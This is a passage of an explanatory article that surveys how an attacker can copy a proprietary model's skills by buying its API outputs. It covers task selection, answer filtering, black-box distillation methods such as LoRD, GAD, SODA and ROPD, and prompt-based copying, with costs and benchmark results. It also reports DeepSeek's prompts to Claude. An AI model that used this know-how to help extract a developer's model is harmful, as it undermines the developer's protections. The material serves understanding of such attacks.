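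Most of the experiments varied one stage of the process, then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 10,000 generated records. The tests were 100 bug repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and two sets of command-line tasks, TBLite and Terminal-Bench 2.0. The scores below are averages over the three sets of tasks.

| Stage | Option | Score | Alternative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
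| Source of tasks | SWE-Smith, the best of 95 | 18.8% | AgentTuning-OS, the worst | 2.0% |
| Number of sources | 4 | 18.2% | 32 | 15.0% |
| Selection of tasks | Longest GPT-5 responses | 17.4% | Random | 14.1% |
| Target | GLM-4.7 | 18.2% | GPT-5.3-Codex | 11.9% |
| Selection of records | At least 5 turns | 18.0% | Random, same total length | 14.5% |

The source of the tasks made the largest difference, and the best source depended on the skill. SWE-Smith, a set of synthetic bug repairs, gave 32.3% on SWE-bench but only 6.4% on Terminal-Bench. Questions from SuperUser, a forum about using computers, gave 13.3% on SWE-bench and 10.9% on Terminal-Bench. Raoof and colleagues mixed four sources because they wanted a model that could do both kinds of work. Someone copying only bug repair might do better with SWE-Smith alone.

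The result for targets is more surprising, because GPT-5.3-Codex was the best of the five candidates at the benchmarks themselves, yet its records produced the worst copy. The results for GLM-4.7, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5, all open models, were within half a point of each other. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project by many of the same researchers, reports something similar. Training on answers from QwQ-32B gave 29.5% on code benchmarks, compared with 27.2% for answers from DeepSeek-R1, generally the stronger model. Longer records made better training data, so GPT-5.3-Codex may have been a poor target because a very capable agent finishes in fewer steps and leaves less to imitate, though the experiments do not establish this. Still, the most expensive model on the market is not necessarily the best one for an attacker to copy.

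Selecting tasks by the length of GPT-5's responses appears to favour difficult tasks, but choosing the *shortest* responses also beat random selection, scoring 16.0%, so some of the gain may be noise. Rewriting tasks to make them harder, which had worked well for WizardCoder, gave no reliable improvement at this scale. Code Alpaca's tasks were simple enough to benefit from extra difficulty, but real computing problems may not be.

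### One synthesis prompt from start to finish

Suppose an attacker wants to copy the skill of writing Python and uses OSS-Instruct. The example is invented. The seed is one line from a public repository, and the target turns it into a task:

```
Seed: totals[row["city"]] += row["amount"]

Task: Write total_by_city(rows). Each row is a dictionary with a city
      and an amount. Return the total amount for each city.
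```

The attacker asks for three answers. All of them create an empty dictionary called `totals`, loop over the rows and return `totals`. They differ only in the line inside the loop:

```python
# Answer A
totals[row["city"]] += row["amount"]

# Answer B
totals[row["city"]] = row["amount"]

# Answer C
totals[row["city"]] = totals.get(row["city"], 0) + row["amount"]
```

A syntax check of the kind Li and colleagues used accepts all three. Running them is more informative:

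| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rows | pass | pass | pass |
| One row for Rome | fail | pass | pass |
| Two rows for Rome | fail | fail | pass |

Answer A crashes because it adds to a total that does not exist yet. Answer B keeps only the last amount for each city, so it would pass a test suite in which no city repeats. Real test suites also miss wrong programs. HumanEval has an average of 9.6 tests per problem, and HumanEval+ has 774.8. GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 72.6% on HumanEval but 65.9% on HumanEval+, so about 9% of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

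The attacker also needs tests, which the target can generate. But if the target's code is based on a misreading of the task, its tests may be based on the same misreading.

Filtering by majority agreement doesn't require tests with known answers. The attacker runs all the programs on the same inputs and keeps those whose outputs match the most common result. Here the three programs give three different results for two rows of Rome, so the attacker would have to buy more answers. If most of those made the same mistake as B, the attacker would keep the programs with that mistake.

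### One summarisation prompt

For summarisation, the attacker can take the function straight from a repository and needs only the target's description of it:

```python
# Summarise this function in one sentence.
def unique(items):
    seen = set()
    result = []
    for x in items:
        if x not in seen:
            seen.add(x)
            result.append(x)
    return result
```

Here are two possible answers:

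```
A: Removes duplicates from a list and sorts it.
B: Returns the items without duplicates, in order of first appearance.
```

Summary A is wrong because the function never sorts anything. Both summaries pass a length check, and neither can be tested by running it. A majority vote is hard to apply because two correct summaries may share few words. The obvious choice is to ask another model whether the summary matches the code.

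The attacker can also test a summary indirectly, by asking a model to rewrite the function from the summary alone and then comparing the two functions. Given A, the model would probably write `sorted(set(items))`, which turns `[3, 1, 3]` into `[1, 3]`, while the original returns `[3, 1]`. The benchmark HumanEvalExplain scores explanations of code in this way. *Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (2024) reports that WizardCoder scored 32.5% on the Python part, well below its 57.3% for writing code. However, a failure on HumanEvalExplain can come from either the explanation or the rewriting. Filtering summaries this way would also favour long ones that describe every line.

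| Filter | What it can detect | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax check | Code that does not parse | Valid code that does the wrong thing |
| Unit tests | Crashes and wrong results on the tested inputs | Errors on other inputs, unreadable code |
| Majority agreement | Answers unlike the target's usual one | Mistakes the target makes most of the time |
| Grading by another model | False descriptions, missed requirements, poor wording | Errors the grader does not notice |

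### Is filtering worth the money?

A rejected answer costs as much as an accepted one. If each answer costs *c* and a share *r* of the answers pass the filter, the cost per usable answer is *c*/*r*, which doubles when the filter rejects half of them.

Guha and colleagues tested whether filtering leaves answers good enough to justify discarding the rest. They generated 63,200 answers, applied a filter and trained on 31,600 of those that passed. In maths, a model trained on a random selection scored 64.8%, one trained on answers that a GPT model had verified scored 61.4%, and one trained on all 63,200 scored 65.6%. For code, the best filter was a simple text classifier that had learned to tell DeepSeek-R1's answers from those of a weaker model, but training on everything worked about as well. They decided not to filter answers.

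Removing wrong answers doesn't help, and the reason may be that a target makes most of its mistakes on hard tasks, so filtering for correctness leaves an easier dataset. A wrong answer can also contain many useful steps, and Wei and colleagues deliberately kept incomplete solutions for a similar reason. There must be a limit to this, though, since better outputs clearly improved the Self-Instruct data, where about four in ten outputs were unacceptable.

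Raoof and colleagues compared filters for agent sessions, including filters for short records, timeouts and the use of subagents, but they didn't test keeping only the sessions in which the agent solved the task. Their results therefore don't show whether filtering sessions by testing the outcome would produce a better copy.

An attacker can also repair unusable answers. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) describes a robotics experiment where some answers relied on information that the copy would not have. Leaving these out gave a success rate of 55.2%. Rewriting them and keeping those a judge accepted gave 64.6%, but this also made the dataset almost 50% larger, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data.

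### More answers or more tasks

Suppose a skill consists of 1,000 equally common patterns, and each prompt exercises one at random. After *N* prompts, the expected share of patterns covered is

1 − (1 − 1/1000)^*N*.

The first 1,000 prompts cover 63% of the patterns, the second 1,000 add 23 percentage points, and the third 1,000 add less than 9. Real skills have some very common patterns and many rare ones, so coverage rises faster at first but takes much longer to complete. Repeating a prompt covers no new pattern, though it may show the copy another way to handle one already covered.

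Experiments, including those by Li and colleagues, show the same flattening. With Self-Instruct, human ratings almost stopped improving after 16,000 tasks, and the score on standard language tasks levelled off after a few hundred.

Whether an attacker should find new questions or request more answers to existing ones depends on how many answers each question already has. Guha and colleagues compared 1, 4 and 16 answers per question while keeping the dataset at 31,600 examples. Results for code and science were similar throughout, even though 16 answers per question required only about 2,000 questions. The attacker pays for the same number of answers either way, but has fewer questions to find when each one gets more answers.

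With agents, collecting more sessions for the same tasks stopped helping in larger datasets. When Raoof and colleagues used this method to go from 31,600 to 100,000 records, scores rose 3 points on SWE-bench and fell 2 on Terminal-Bench, both within the margin of error. One of their four sources, a forum about the cryptocurrency Tezos, had only 997 distinct tasks. If it supplied a quarter of the records, each task would appear about 25 times.

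They then had a model rewrite the Tezos questions into more than 21,000 versions. This time, increasing the data from 31,600 to 100,000 records raised scores by 7.7 points on SWE-bench and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench. The rewriting introduced no new underlying problems, so even superficial variety may have helped. But they had also collected more sessions for tasks that drew long responses from a small GPT-5 model, which could explain part of the gain.

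Adding weaker sources is a poor way to get variety. At 100,000 records, a mix of eight sources scored slightly higher than a mix of four on all three benchmarks, but the researchers did not consider the margins reliable. A mix of sixteen scored lower than the mix of four on all three. Guha and colleagues also got 27.3% on code with the two best sources and 20.8% with sixteen. New tasks help most when they come from sources as good as the existing ones and the attacker already has many answers to each existing task.

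The budget matters much more for agents than for short snippets. In one experiment by Raoof and colleagues, 9,859 records contained about 145 million tokens, or nearly 15,000 each. At that length, 100,000 records would contain roughly 1.5 billion tokens. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices given earlier, they would cost about $12,000 if all the tokens were input and $59,000 if all were output. The real bill could be considerably higher, because an agent normally resends the earlier part of the session at every turn.

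## Training a smaller model on the target's text

Li and colleagues trained all their copies by fine-tuning a small model on the target's answers. Plain fine-tuning is cheap and simple, but it leaves the copy with predictable weaknesses. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to train better copies from the same text.

### What the text leaves out

Classic distillation compares two full lists of probabilities at every position in a text. Let pᵢ(v) be the probability that the target gives to token v at position i, and qᵢ(v) the probability that the copy gives to it. Both depend on the prompt and on the tokens before position i. The loss is

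Σᵢ Σᵥ pᵢ(v) · ln( pᵢ(v) / qᵢ(v) ),

which is zero when the two models agree everywhere. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a study of models that operate websites, notes that this requires the target's whole distribution and a shared tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The strongest models usually provide neither.

Sequence-level distillation needs only the answer y that the target wrote. Its loss is

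−Σᵢ ln qᵢ(yᵢ),

which falls as the copy gives more probability to each token of that answer. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, introduced the method for machine translation, using a teacher they had trained themselves. They replaced the teacher's distribution over all possible translations with one output, found by a search for the most probable sentence. They admitted that a single sentence seems a poor substitute, but argued that in translation much of the probability lies on one output. That is less likely for a code summary or a chat reply, which can take many forms.

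Suppose the target summarises the averaging function from earlier in three tokens, "Returns the average". Here are its probabilities and those of two invented copies:

| Position | Token | Target | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | the | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | mean | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 3 | sum | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

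Both copies match the target at the first two positions, including on the tokens left out of the table. The text-only loss is −(ln 0.70 + ln 0.90 + ln 0.60) = 0.97 for both. The classic loss is 0 for copy A and 0.35 · ln 7 − 0.05 · ln 7 = 0.58 for copy B. Copy B calls an average a sum about a third of the time, but its text-only loss on this answer is the same as that of a perfect match.

When an answer uses "average", the text-only loss would fall further if the copy gave that word a probability of 1, even though the target writes "mean" about a third of the time. Training on thousands of similar functions corrects this, because about 35% of the answers use "mean", but the attacker has to pay for every answer.

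An answer also contains both the target's decision and its phrasing. A small model trained on the text has to learn both, and *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* reports that the phrasing of leading models is hard for small models to predict. Learning the phrasing is wasted effort if the attacker only wants a model that clicks the right buttons.

### Why early mistakes spread

During plain fine-tuning, the copy predicts each token from the target's own earlier tokens. In use, it has to continue from whatever it has written itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. For example, a copy might make one slip in the function that adds up amounts by city:

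```python
def total_by_city(rows):
    totals = []     # the target would have written {}
    for row in rows:
        totals[row["city"]] = totals.get(row["city"], 0) + row["amount"]
    return totals
```

If the copy begins with `[]` where the target would write `{}`, and then writes every later line as the target would, the function crashes because a list has no `get` method. The training answers all began with `{}`, so none showed how to continue after `[]`. If the copy has a 1% chance at each token of writing something the target would not, a 200-token answer has a 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%, chance of containing at least one such token. Many of these differences are harmless, but the copy gets no practice at recovering from the others.

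In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out a related weakness. The target's answers show the copy what to do, but not which of its own habits are bad.

Plain fine-tuning can damage skills a model already has. In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GPT-5-Chat's answers to general chat prompts, only 3.4% of which concerned maths. The model's accuracy on Math500, a set of 500 maths problems, fell from 46.4% to 39.8%. The small share of maths in the data may explain this drop just as well as exposure bias does.

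The remedy is on-policy training, in which the copy writes its own answers and gets feedback on them. When the target's probabilities are available, the target can score every token the copy writes. An attacker whose API access returns only text needs another source of feedback.

### LoRD

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, get feedback from the way the copy changes during training. For each prompt, they have one answer from the target and proceed as follows:

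1. The copy writes two answers of its own.
2. After a round of training, they measure how much the probability of each answer has changed.
3. They treat the answer that gained more as the better one, y⁺, and the other as the worse one, y⁻. An answer that becomes more likely as the copy learns from the target probably resembles the target's answer.
4. If y⁺ is still too improbable and has gained too little, the target's answer takes its place.

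With y* for the target's answer, the loss is

σ( ln[q(y⁻)/q(y⁺)] + clip( ln[q(y⁻)/q(y*)] ) ).

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and clip limits the size of the second term. Training makes the worse answer less likely relative to both of the others. Because the copy learns partly from its own sentences, it also picks up less of any watermark in the target's text.

Liang and colleagues trained Llama3-8B to copy GPT-3.5-turbo, using two A100 graphics processors. With 64 queries, the copy's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, rose from 62.2% to 76.0% with plain fine-tuning and to 78.5% with LoRD. The target scored 82.8%. With 16 queries, the copy's score for translation from Finnish rose from 8.5 to 17.3 BLEU with plain fine-tuning and to 19.6 with LoRD. LoRD's advantage was only 0.4 points for Czech and 0.6 for German, and the two methods showed no clear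 difference in summarisation.

Sixteen answers cannot teach a model Finnish, so Llama3-8B must already have been fairly good at it. Most of the gain probably came from learning what kind of output the test required, as may also have happened with the C# translations. Liang and colleagues also report that LoRD reached its best PIQA score with 87% fewer queries than plain fine-tuning. But they tried at most about a thousand queries, which would cost very little at current prices.

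### Generative Adversarial Distillation

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, train a second model, the discriminator, to distinguish the target's answers from the copy's. It gives each answer a score D, and its loss is

−ln σ( D(target's answer) − D(copy's answer) ),

which falls as the target's answers score higher than the copy's. The copy's score then serves as its reward. The method, known as GAD, alternates between the two models, so the discriminator keeps adapting as the copy gets harder to tell from the target.

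For the copy's updates, GAD uses an algorithm called GRPO. The copy writes eight answers to the same prompt, and each one gets an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / (their standard deviation).

GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

The attacker buys the target's answers once. Ye and colleagues collected about 200,000 from GPT-5-Chat, fine-tuned the copy on them for one pass while also training the discriminator, and then ran two passes of adversarial training. The copy had to generate eight answers per prompt, or about 3.2 million over those two passes. Training a 14-billion-parameter copy took about 30 hours on 16 H100 graphics processors.

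GPT-4o marked each copy's answer, and a reference answer it had written itself, from 1 to 10. The score is the copy's mark as a percentage of the two marks combined, so 50 means the marks were equal. The table shows results on the main chat test, where GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7. The last column gives the scores Chen and colleagues report for SODA, described below.

| Copy | Before training | Plain fine-tuning | GAD | SODA |
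|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | not reported |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.8 |

GAD scored between 0.5 and 1.6 points higher than plain fine-tuning. If the reference gets 8 out of 10, an increase from 49.2 to 50.8 corresponds to about half a mark. Ye and colleagues describe the 14-billion-parameter copy as comparable to its target, but the same model was only 1.7 points behind GPT-5-Chat before any training, so this test barely separated the two to begin with. GAD's answers were also longer, which could have raised its score if the judge favours length. The 7-billion-parameter copy averaged 414 tokens, compared with 320 after plain fine-tuning and 329 for the target. Human judges also chose GAD more than half the time in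 almost all comparisons.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) reran GAD in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, with the same GPT-5-Chat answers and three other judges. For Qwen2.5-7B, GAD's average advantage over plain fine-tuning was 0.5, 0.1 or 1.9 points, depending on the judge. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was between 1.1 and 2.4 points. The advantage seems real, but it is small and uneven.

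They also prove what an ideal discriminator would learn. Its score for an answer y is

ln( p(y) / q(y) ) + a constant for each prompt,

where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the target and the copy give to the whole answer. In their example, the target gives one kind of answer with probability 0.8 and another with 0.2, while the copy has these the other way round. The ideal scores then differ by ln 16, or 2.77, in favour of the first kind. A discriminator can thus estimate, from text alone, some of the information that the API withholds. A real one has limited data and only approximates this.

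### SODA

SODA gets its feedback from the copy's original bad habits. Before any training, the small model answers every prompt once. Chen and colleagues pair each of these answers with the target's answer to the same prompt, on the assumption that the target's is better. They fine-tune the small model on the target's answers and then apply direct preference optimisation, which minimises

−ln σ( β ln[q(y*)/q₀(y*)] − β ln[q(y⁻)/q₀(y⁻)] ).

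Here y* is the target's answer, y⁻ is the small model's original answer, q₀ is the copy as it stood after fine-tuning, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss ties the copy to q₀. Training makes the target's answers more likely and the small model's original answers less likely. It needs no discriminator and no new answers from the copy.

Training the 7-billion-parameter copy on eight H100s took about 4 hours with SODA and 40 with GAD. SODA used 36.6 GB of memory per processor, compared with GAD's 50.4. The original answers took less than half an hour to generate. SODA's scores equalled or exceeded GAD's in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 0.9 points on average. However, Chen and colleagues took the scores for GAD and plain fine-tuning from the earlier paper instead of running those methods themselves. They always chose the copy's most probable token and averaged the judge's scores over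 both orders of presentation, whereas Ye and colleagues sampled their answers with some randomness. These changes in method could account for much of the 0.9-point gap, but they are less likely to explain the differences in time and memory.

### Calibrating the rewards

Cui and colleagues kept GAD's overall design but found a fault in its rewards. The discriminator is trained to separate the target's answers from the copy's, while GRPO needs scores that show which of the copy's eight answers is best. These aims can conflict because, for a given average score, the discriminator's loss is lowest when all the copy's answers score the same. Suppose the target's answer scores 2 and two of the copy's answers both score 0. The discriminator's average loss is 0.13. If the copy's answers score −1 and 1 instead, their average is unchanged and GRPO has a difference to learn from, but the loss rises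 to 0.18.

GRPO then magnifies whatever differences remain. Rewards of 2.01, 2.00 and 1.99 produce the same advantages as rewards of 3, 2 and 1, so a tiny discriminator error can reverse a close ranking and train the copy in the wrong direction. In a full GAD run, the spread of rewards within a group was less than 15% of the overall spread in about 8.5% of groups.

Their method, GRGC, makes two changes. It adds a penalty to the discriminator's loss,

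0.01 · (1/N) Σⱼ (r₍ⱼ₎ − mean − zⱼ)²,

where r₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th lowest of the N rewards and zⱼ is its position if the rewards followed a bell curve. For eight answers, the positions are about 0.16, 0.49, 0.89 and 1.53 on either side of the mean. This keeps the rewards apart. Then, before GRPO computes the advantages, GRGC standardises the rewards and raises their size to the power 1.5, keeping the sign, which widens the larger gaps.

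The copies learned from GPT-5-Chat and had 1 to 3 billion parameters. The judge was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, so these scores are not comparable with those in the previous table.

| Copy | Before training | Plain fine-tuning | GAD | GRGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.79 | 47.06 | 48.44 | 50.19 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.93 | 45.43 | 46.05 | 47.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.46 | 45.99 | 46.51 | 49.07 |
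| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.50 | 43.04 | 42.57 | 44.68 |

GRGC's answers were about as long as the target's, so length is unlikely to explain its lead over GAD. GRGC also did better on Math500, which doesn't involve a judge. Only GRGC improved on the original model's accuracy of 46.4%, scoring 49.6%, while GAD scored 44.0% and plain fine-tuning 39.8%. GRGC's two changes add about 0.1% to GAD's training time. Training the 3-billion-parameter copy with GAD for 1,500 steps takes about 26 hours on eight A100s, at 62 seconds per step.

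### Where the methods disagree

Ye and colleagues believe that the discriminator must keep training as the copy changes. When they froze it, the copy learned to exploit it after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens. By contrast, when Chen and colleagues replaced the copy's original answers with newer ones partway through training, the score of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen copy fell from 49.2 to 48.5 or 47.8, depending on when they replaced them.

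The two results conflict less than they seem to, because SODA and GAD treat the copy's answers differently. SODA treats them all as bad. This is mostly true early in training, but a half-trained copy produces many good answers, and SODA would train it to avoid them. GAD scores new answers and uses the scores to determine whether to encourage them. Old mistakes may still be useful in GAD, though. Ma and colleagues raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points by replacing half of the discriminator's examples from the current copy with examples from earlier in training.

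Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, attribute the problem to the feedback, since a single score does not show what is wrong with an answer. In their method, ROPD, the target compares four of its own answers with eight from the copy and writes a list of 4 to 12 criteria, such as whether a proof factorises an expression correctly. The target then checks each of the copy's answers against the list, and the answer's reward is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

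The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on about 17,000 maths problems with GPT-5.2 as the target. Accuracy on AIME24, a maths competition, rose from 24.2% to 27.5% with GAD and to 65.0% with ROPD. GAD rewards answers for resembling the target's, and a wrong solution can closely resemble a right one. But most of ROPD's gain did not depend on the criteria, since accuracy still reached 62.5% when the target gave each answer only an overall score. Some of the improvement may also have come from ability Qwen3-4B already had, because the researchers had switched off its long-reasoning mode.

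A second experiment suggests that a copy may not be limited by lack of access to the target's probabilities. Hong and colleagues used an open model as the target, so they could compare ROPD, which used only text, with on-policy training on the target's probabilities. ROPD scored 63.3% on AIME24, compared with 47.9% for the standard probability method and 26.7% for plain fine-tuning. The target's probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. Given one correct and one incorrect solution from the copy, the target gave the correct one the higher probability only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance.

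ROPD needs the target throughout training, which is a drawback for an attacker. Each of the eight answers is judged on up to 12 criteria, so the attacker has to pay for as many as 96 verdicts per prompt. GAD, SODA and GRGC can reuse the same purchased answers indefinitely.

### The limit set by size and prior training

A small model may be unable to represent everything the target does. Ye and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated target whose outputs form several clusters and a copy that can form only one. Plain fine-tuning spreads the copy's single cluster across all of the target's, so the copy often produces outputs that the target rarely would. GAD instead concentrates the copy on a cluster it can reproduce, which gives a better result but still misses the target's other clusters.

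Training narrows the differences between models of different sizes but does not remove them. With GAD, the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen copies scored 48.9, 50.8 and 52.1. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.7, about the same as the trained 3-billion-parameter copy. In this test, copying GPT-5-Chat raised the small model's score roughly as much as doubling its size.

A smaller model's prior knowledge can matter more than its size. Liang and colleagues copied translation skills into seven versions of OPT, an older open model, ranging from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. For German, larger copies did steadily better. For Russian, size made no clear difference below 30 billion parameters, and the largest copy scored lower on Russian than a 1.3-billion-parameter copy did on German. OPT had probably learned little Russian, and training on the target's answers could not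 make up for that. When the researchers copied GPT-4o into several models, a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 slightly exceeded the target's BLEU score, while a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT reached only 56% of that score.

Better answers from the target can even make a small copy worse. Cui and colleagues added "think step by step" to the prompts they sent to Doubao-Seed-2.0, a model from ByteDance. The target's score on the main chat test rose slightly, from 53.23 to 53.58. Here is what happened to the copies:

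| Copy and method | Standard answers | Step-by-step answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, plain fine-tuning | 42.19 | 39.91 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GAD | 44.51 | 39.86 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, plain fine-tuning | 46.65 | 46.09 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GAD | 47.92 | 47.85 |

The 3-billion-parameter copies hardly changed, but both smaller copies ended up below the model's score of 41.93 before training. The share of their answers that beat the reference still rose slightly. The smaller copies may have written more good answers but also more that failed badly, for instance by reaching the length limit.

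An attacker might choose a larger copy to avoid these problems, but it would cost more to train and run. SODA could also lose its advantage. Chen and colleagues expect it to work less well at around 72 billion parameters, where the copy's own answers are often as good as the target's.

### Why reinforcement learning is hard to buy

Developers of leading models now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the results. Buying the answers of a model trained this way is not equivalent to doing the training. The basic update to the weights is

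the average, over answers y that the model itself writes, of A(y) · ∇ ln q(y),

where A(y) measures how much better than usual the answer is, and ∇ ln q(y) is the change in the weights that makes it more likely. If the attacker uses the target's answers instead, the average is over the wrong distribution. Correcting it would require multiplying each term by q(y)/p(y), but p(y) is hidden. Without the correction, training on the target's good answers is just fine-tuning again. The failed attempts the attacker needs are the copy's own, and no API sells those.

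The copy therefore has to generate its own attempts, and Interconnects notes that generation makes up most of the computation in reinforcement learning. A competitor with few graphics processors cannot avoid this computation by sending more prompts to someone else's model.

Attackers can buy grades for those attempts, as in ROPD. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer DeepSeek sent Claude just over 150,000 prompts, some of them grading tasks that used Claude as a source of rewards. One pass through 17,000 problems with eight attempts each would need 136,000 grades, so DeepSeek's total could support an experiment on the scale of Hong and colleagues' but not the training of a leading model. Interconnects calls it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek used Claude's grades in a live training run, because the prompts came from so many separate accounts.

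Code is a partial exception, since test cases can grade a program without the target. An attacker with good tests could fine-tune a small model on the target's answers and then train it further using the test results. The target's answers would give the small model a better starting point, but the attacker would still pay for all the further training.

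## Copying with examples in the prompt and no training

An attacker can also skip training altogether and send the smaller model the target's text in every prompt.

The text can take three forms:

```python
# Fixed examples: the same solved cases every time
small_model.answer(as_examples(pairs[:3]) + new_task)

# Retrieved examples: the cases most like the new task
small_model.answer(as_examples(most_similar(pairs, new_task, 3)) + new_task)

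# Written procedure: advice prepared beforehand
small_model.answer(advice + new_task)
```

To retrieve examples, a program uses a small embedding model to turn each stored task into a list of numbers, a, and the new task into another list, b. It then picks the stored tasks with the highest cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), which is close to 1 when two texts are about similar things.

A written procedure for translating Java into C# might look like this invented one:

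```
Return only the translated method, without a class around it.
Begin method names with a capital letter.
Java's map.get(key) returns null for a missing key. In C#, map[key]
throws an exception, so use TryGetValue.
```

Putting text in a prompt counts as copying only if the text comes from the target model. Many studies use examples that people wrote or advice that a model wrote for itself, so they show what text in a prompt can do but not what can be copied from one model to another.

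### Fixed examples

Some models can now process a million tokens at once, enough for hundreds of solved cases in one prompt. The best-known early study of such prompts is *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* by Agarwal and colleagues (2024). *When Many-Shot Prompting Fails* by Rafiei Oskooei, Cosdan and colleagues (2025) reports that the earlier study found substantial gains on a wide variety of tasks, sometimes equal to those from fine-tuning.

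Their own results for code were less encouraging. They had three Gemini models produce 90,000 translations of programs between six languages, with 0, 5, 25, 125 or 625 examples in the prompt. With 25 examples, the share of translations that compiled rose from 53.8% to 61.8% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and from 57.4% to 61.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With more examples, the share that compiled fell again, and the share of fully correct translations also fell from its peak. They chose the examples at random from a benchmark, so most of the extra ones probably had little to do with the program being translated.

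### Examples retrieved at every step

Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Distillation*, tested copying in the strict sense, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the target. They used two benchmarks for agents. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores in a simulation by typing commands. In AppWorld, it writes code to operate simulated apps such as email and a calendar. Their method works as follows:

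1. The target attempts 500 ALFWorld tasks or 147 AppWorld tasks. A database stores its plan for each task and, for each step, what it observed, a short note of its reasoning and its action.
2. For a new task, the program finds the stored tasks with the most similar goals. The small model sees the target's plans for those and writes its own.
3. Before every action, the program finds the most similar steps in the database and puts them into the prompt, along with the steps around them.

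| Benchmark | Target | GPT-4.1-mini alone | With examples | Llama-3.3-70B alone | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 89% | 18% | 87% | 50% | 87% |
| AppWorld | 83% | 28% | 55% | 11% | 32% |

GPT-4.1-mini almost matched the target on ALFWorld and closed about half the gap on AppWorld. It needed few examples on ALFWorld, scoring 75% with one retrieved example per step, 86% with four, and at most 88% with ten. With a database of only 100 sessions, it still scored 84%.

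Some of GPT-4.1-mini's 69-point gain probably came from information in the recorded sessions about the simulation itself, such as what happens after each command, rather than from Claude's skill. Any model would benefit from that information. Even Claude's score on ALFWorld rose, from 89% to 94%, when the researchers gave it its own sessions as examples.

The researchers' full system also calls the target whenever three answers from the small model disagree. This raised GPT-4.1-mini's scores to 96% on ALFWorld and 66% on AppWorld, but the target chose about 4% of the actions on ALFWorld and 22% on AppWorld. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) also combines retrieval with calls to a stronger model, and reports that the weaker model itself improved on every benchmark.

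### Written procedures

Developers often use the word "skill" for a document of instructions, sometimes with scripts attached, that an agent loads when it is relevant to a task. The usual way to produce one automatically is to let a model attempt some tasks, examine why certain attempts failed, and write down the lessons.

Two well-known methods have a model write advice for itself. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three roles. A generator attempts tasks, a reflector works out what went right or wrong, and a curator adds short notes to a growing list. Rewriting the whole list each time is risky. With an earlier method, one rewrite cut the text from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, lower than with no advice. DeepSeek-V3.1 filled all three roles, to rule out help from a stronger model, and the average score on AppWorld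 rose from 42.4% to 59.4%.

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cai, Cai et al., 2025) adapts GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier. The model attempts each problem five times, compares the good attempts with the bad ones, and writes down what made the difference. These notes replace the advantage that GRPO computes for each attempt. The method raised DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus's accuracy on the AIME25 competition from 67.9% to 73.3%, using 100 maths problems and about $18. Advice that the model wrote without attempting any problems did not help (67.3%).

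If a model can improve this much on its own advice, then advice from the target is only worth copying when it works better than that. Some studies include both:

| Model using the advice | Test | No advice | Its own advice | Another model's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Spreadsheets | 24.3% | 33.6% | 50.5% (Qwen-3.6-27B) |
| Gemma-4-31B | LiveMath | 33.9% | 56.7% | 73.7% (Qwen-3.6-27B) |
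| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Financial labels | 70.7% | 78.3% | 78.5% (GPT-5.1) |

The first two rows come from *WikiSkill* (2026), and the Qwen-3.5-9B result is the clearest evidence that a small model can pick up a skill from a larger related model through text alone. Gemma-4-31B improved as much over using its own advice, but Qwen-3.6-27B is not obviously the stronger of the two. The last row is from Zhang and colleagues, who replaced only the reflector with GPT-5.1, which added just 0.2 points. For that task, nearly all the benefit came from working through the training examples, and it made little difference which model drew the lessons.

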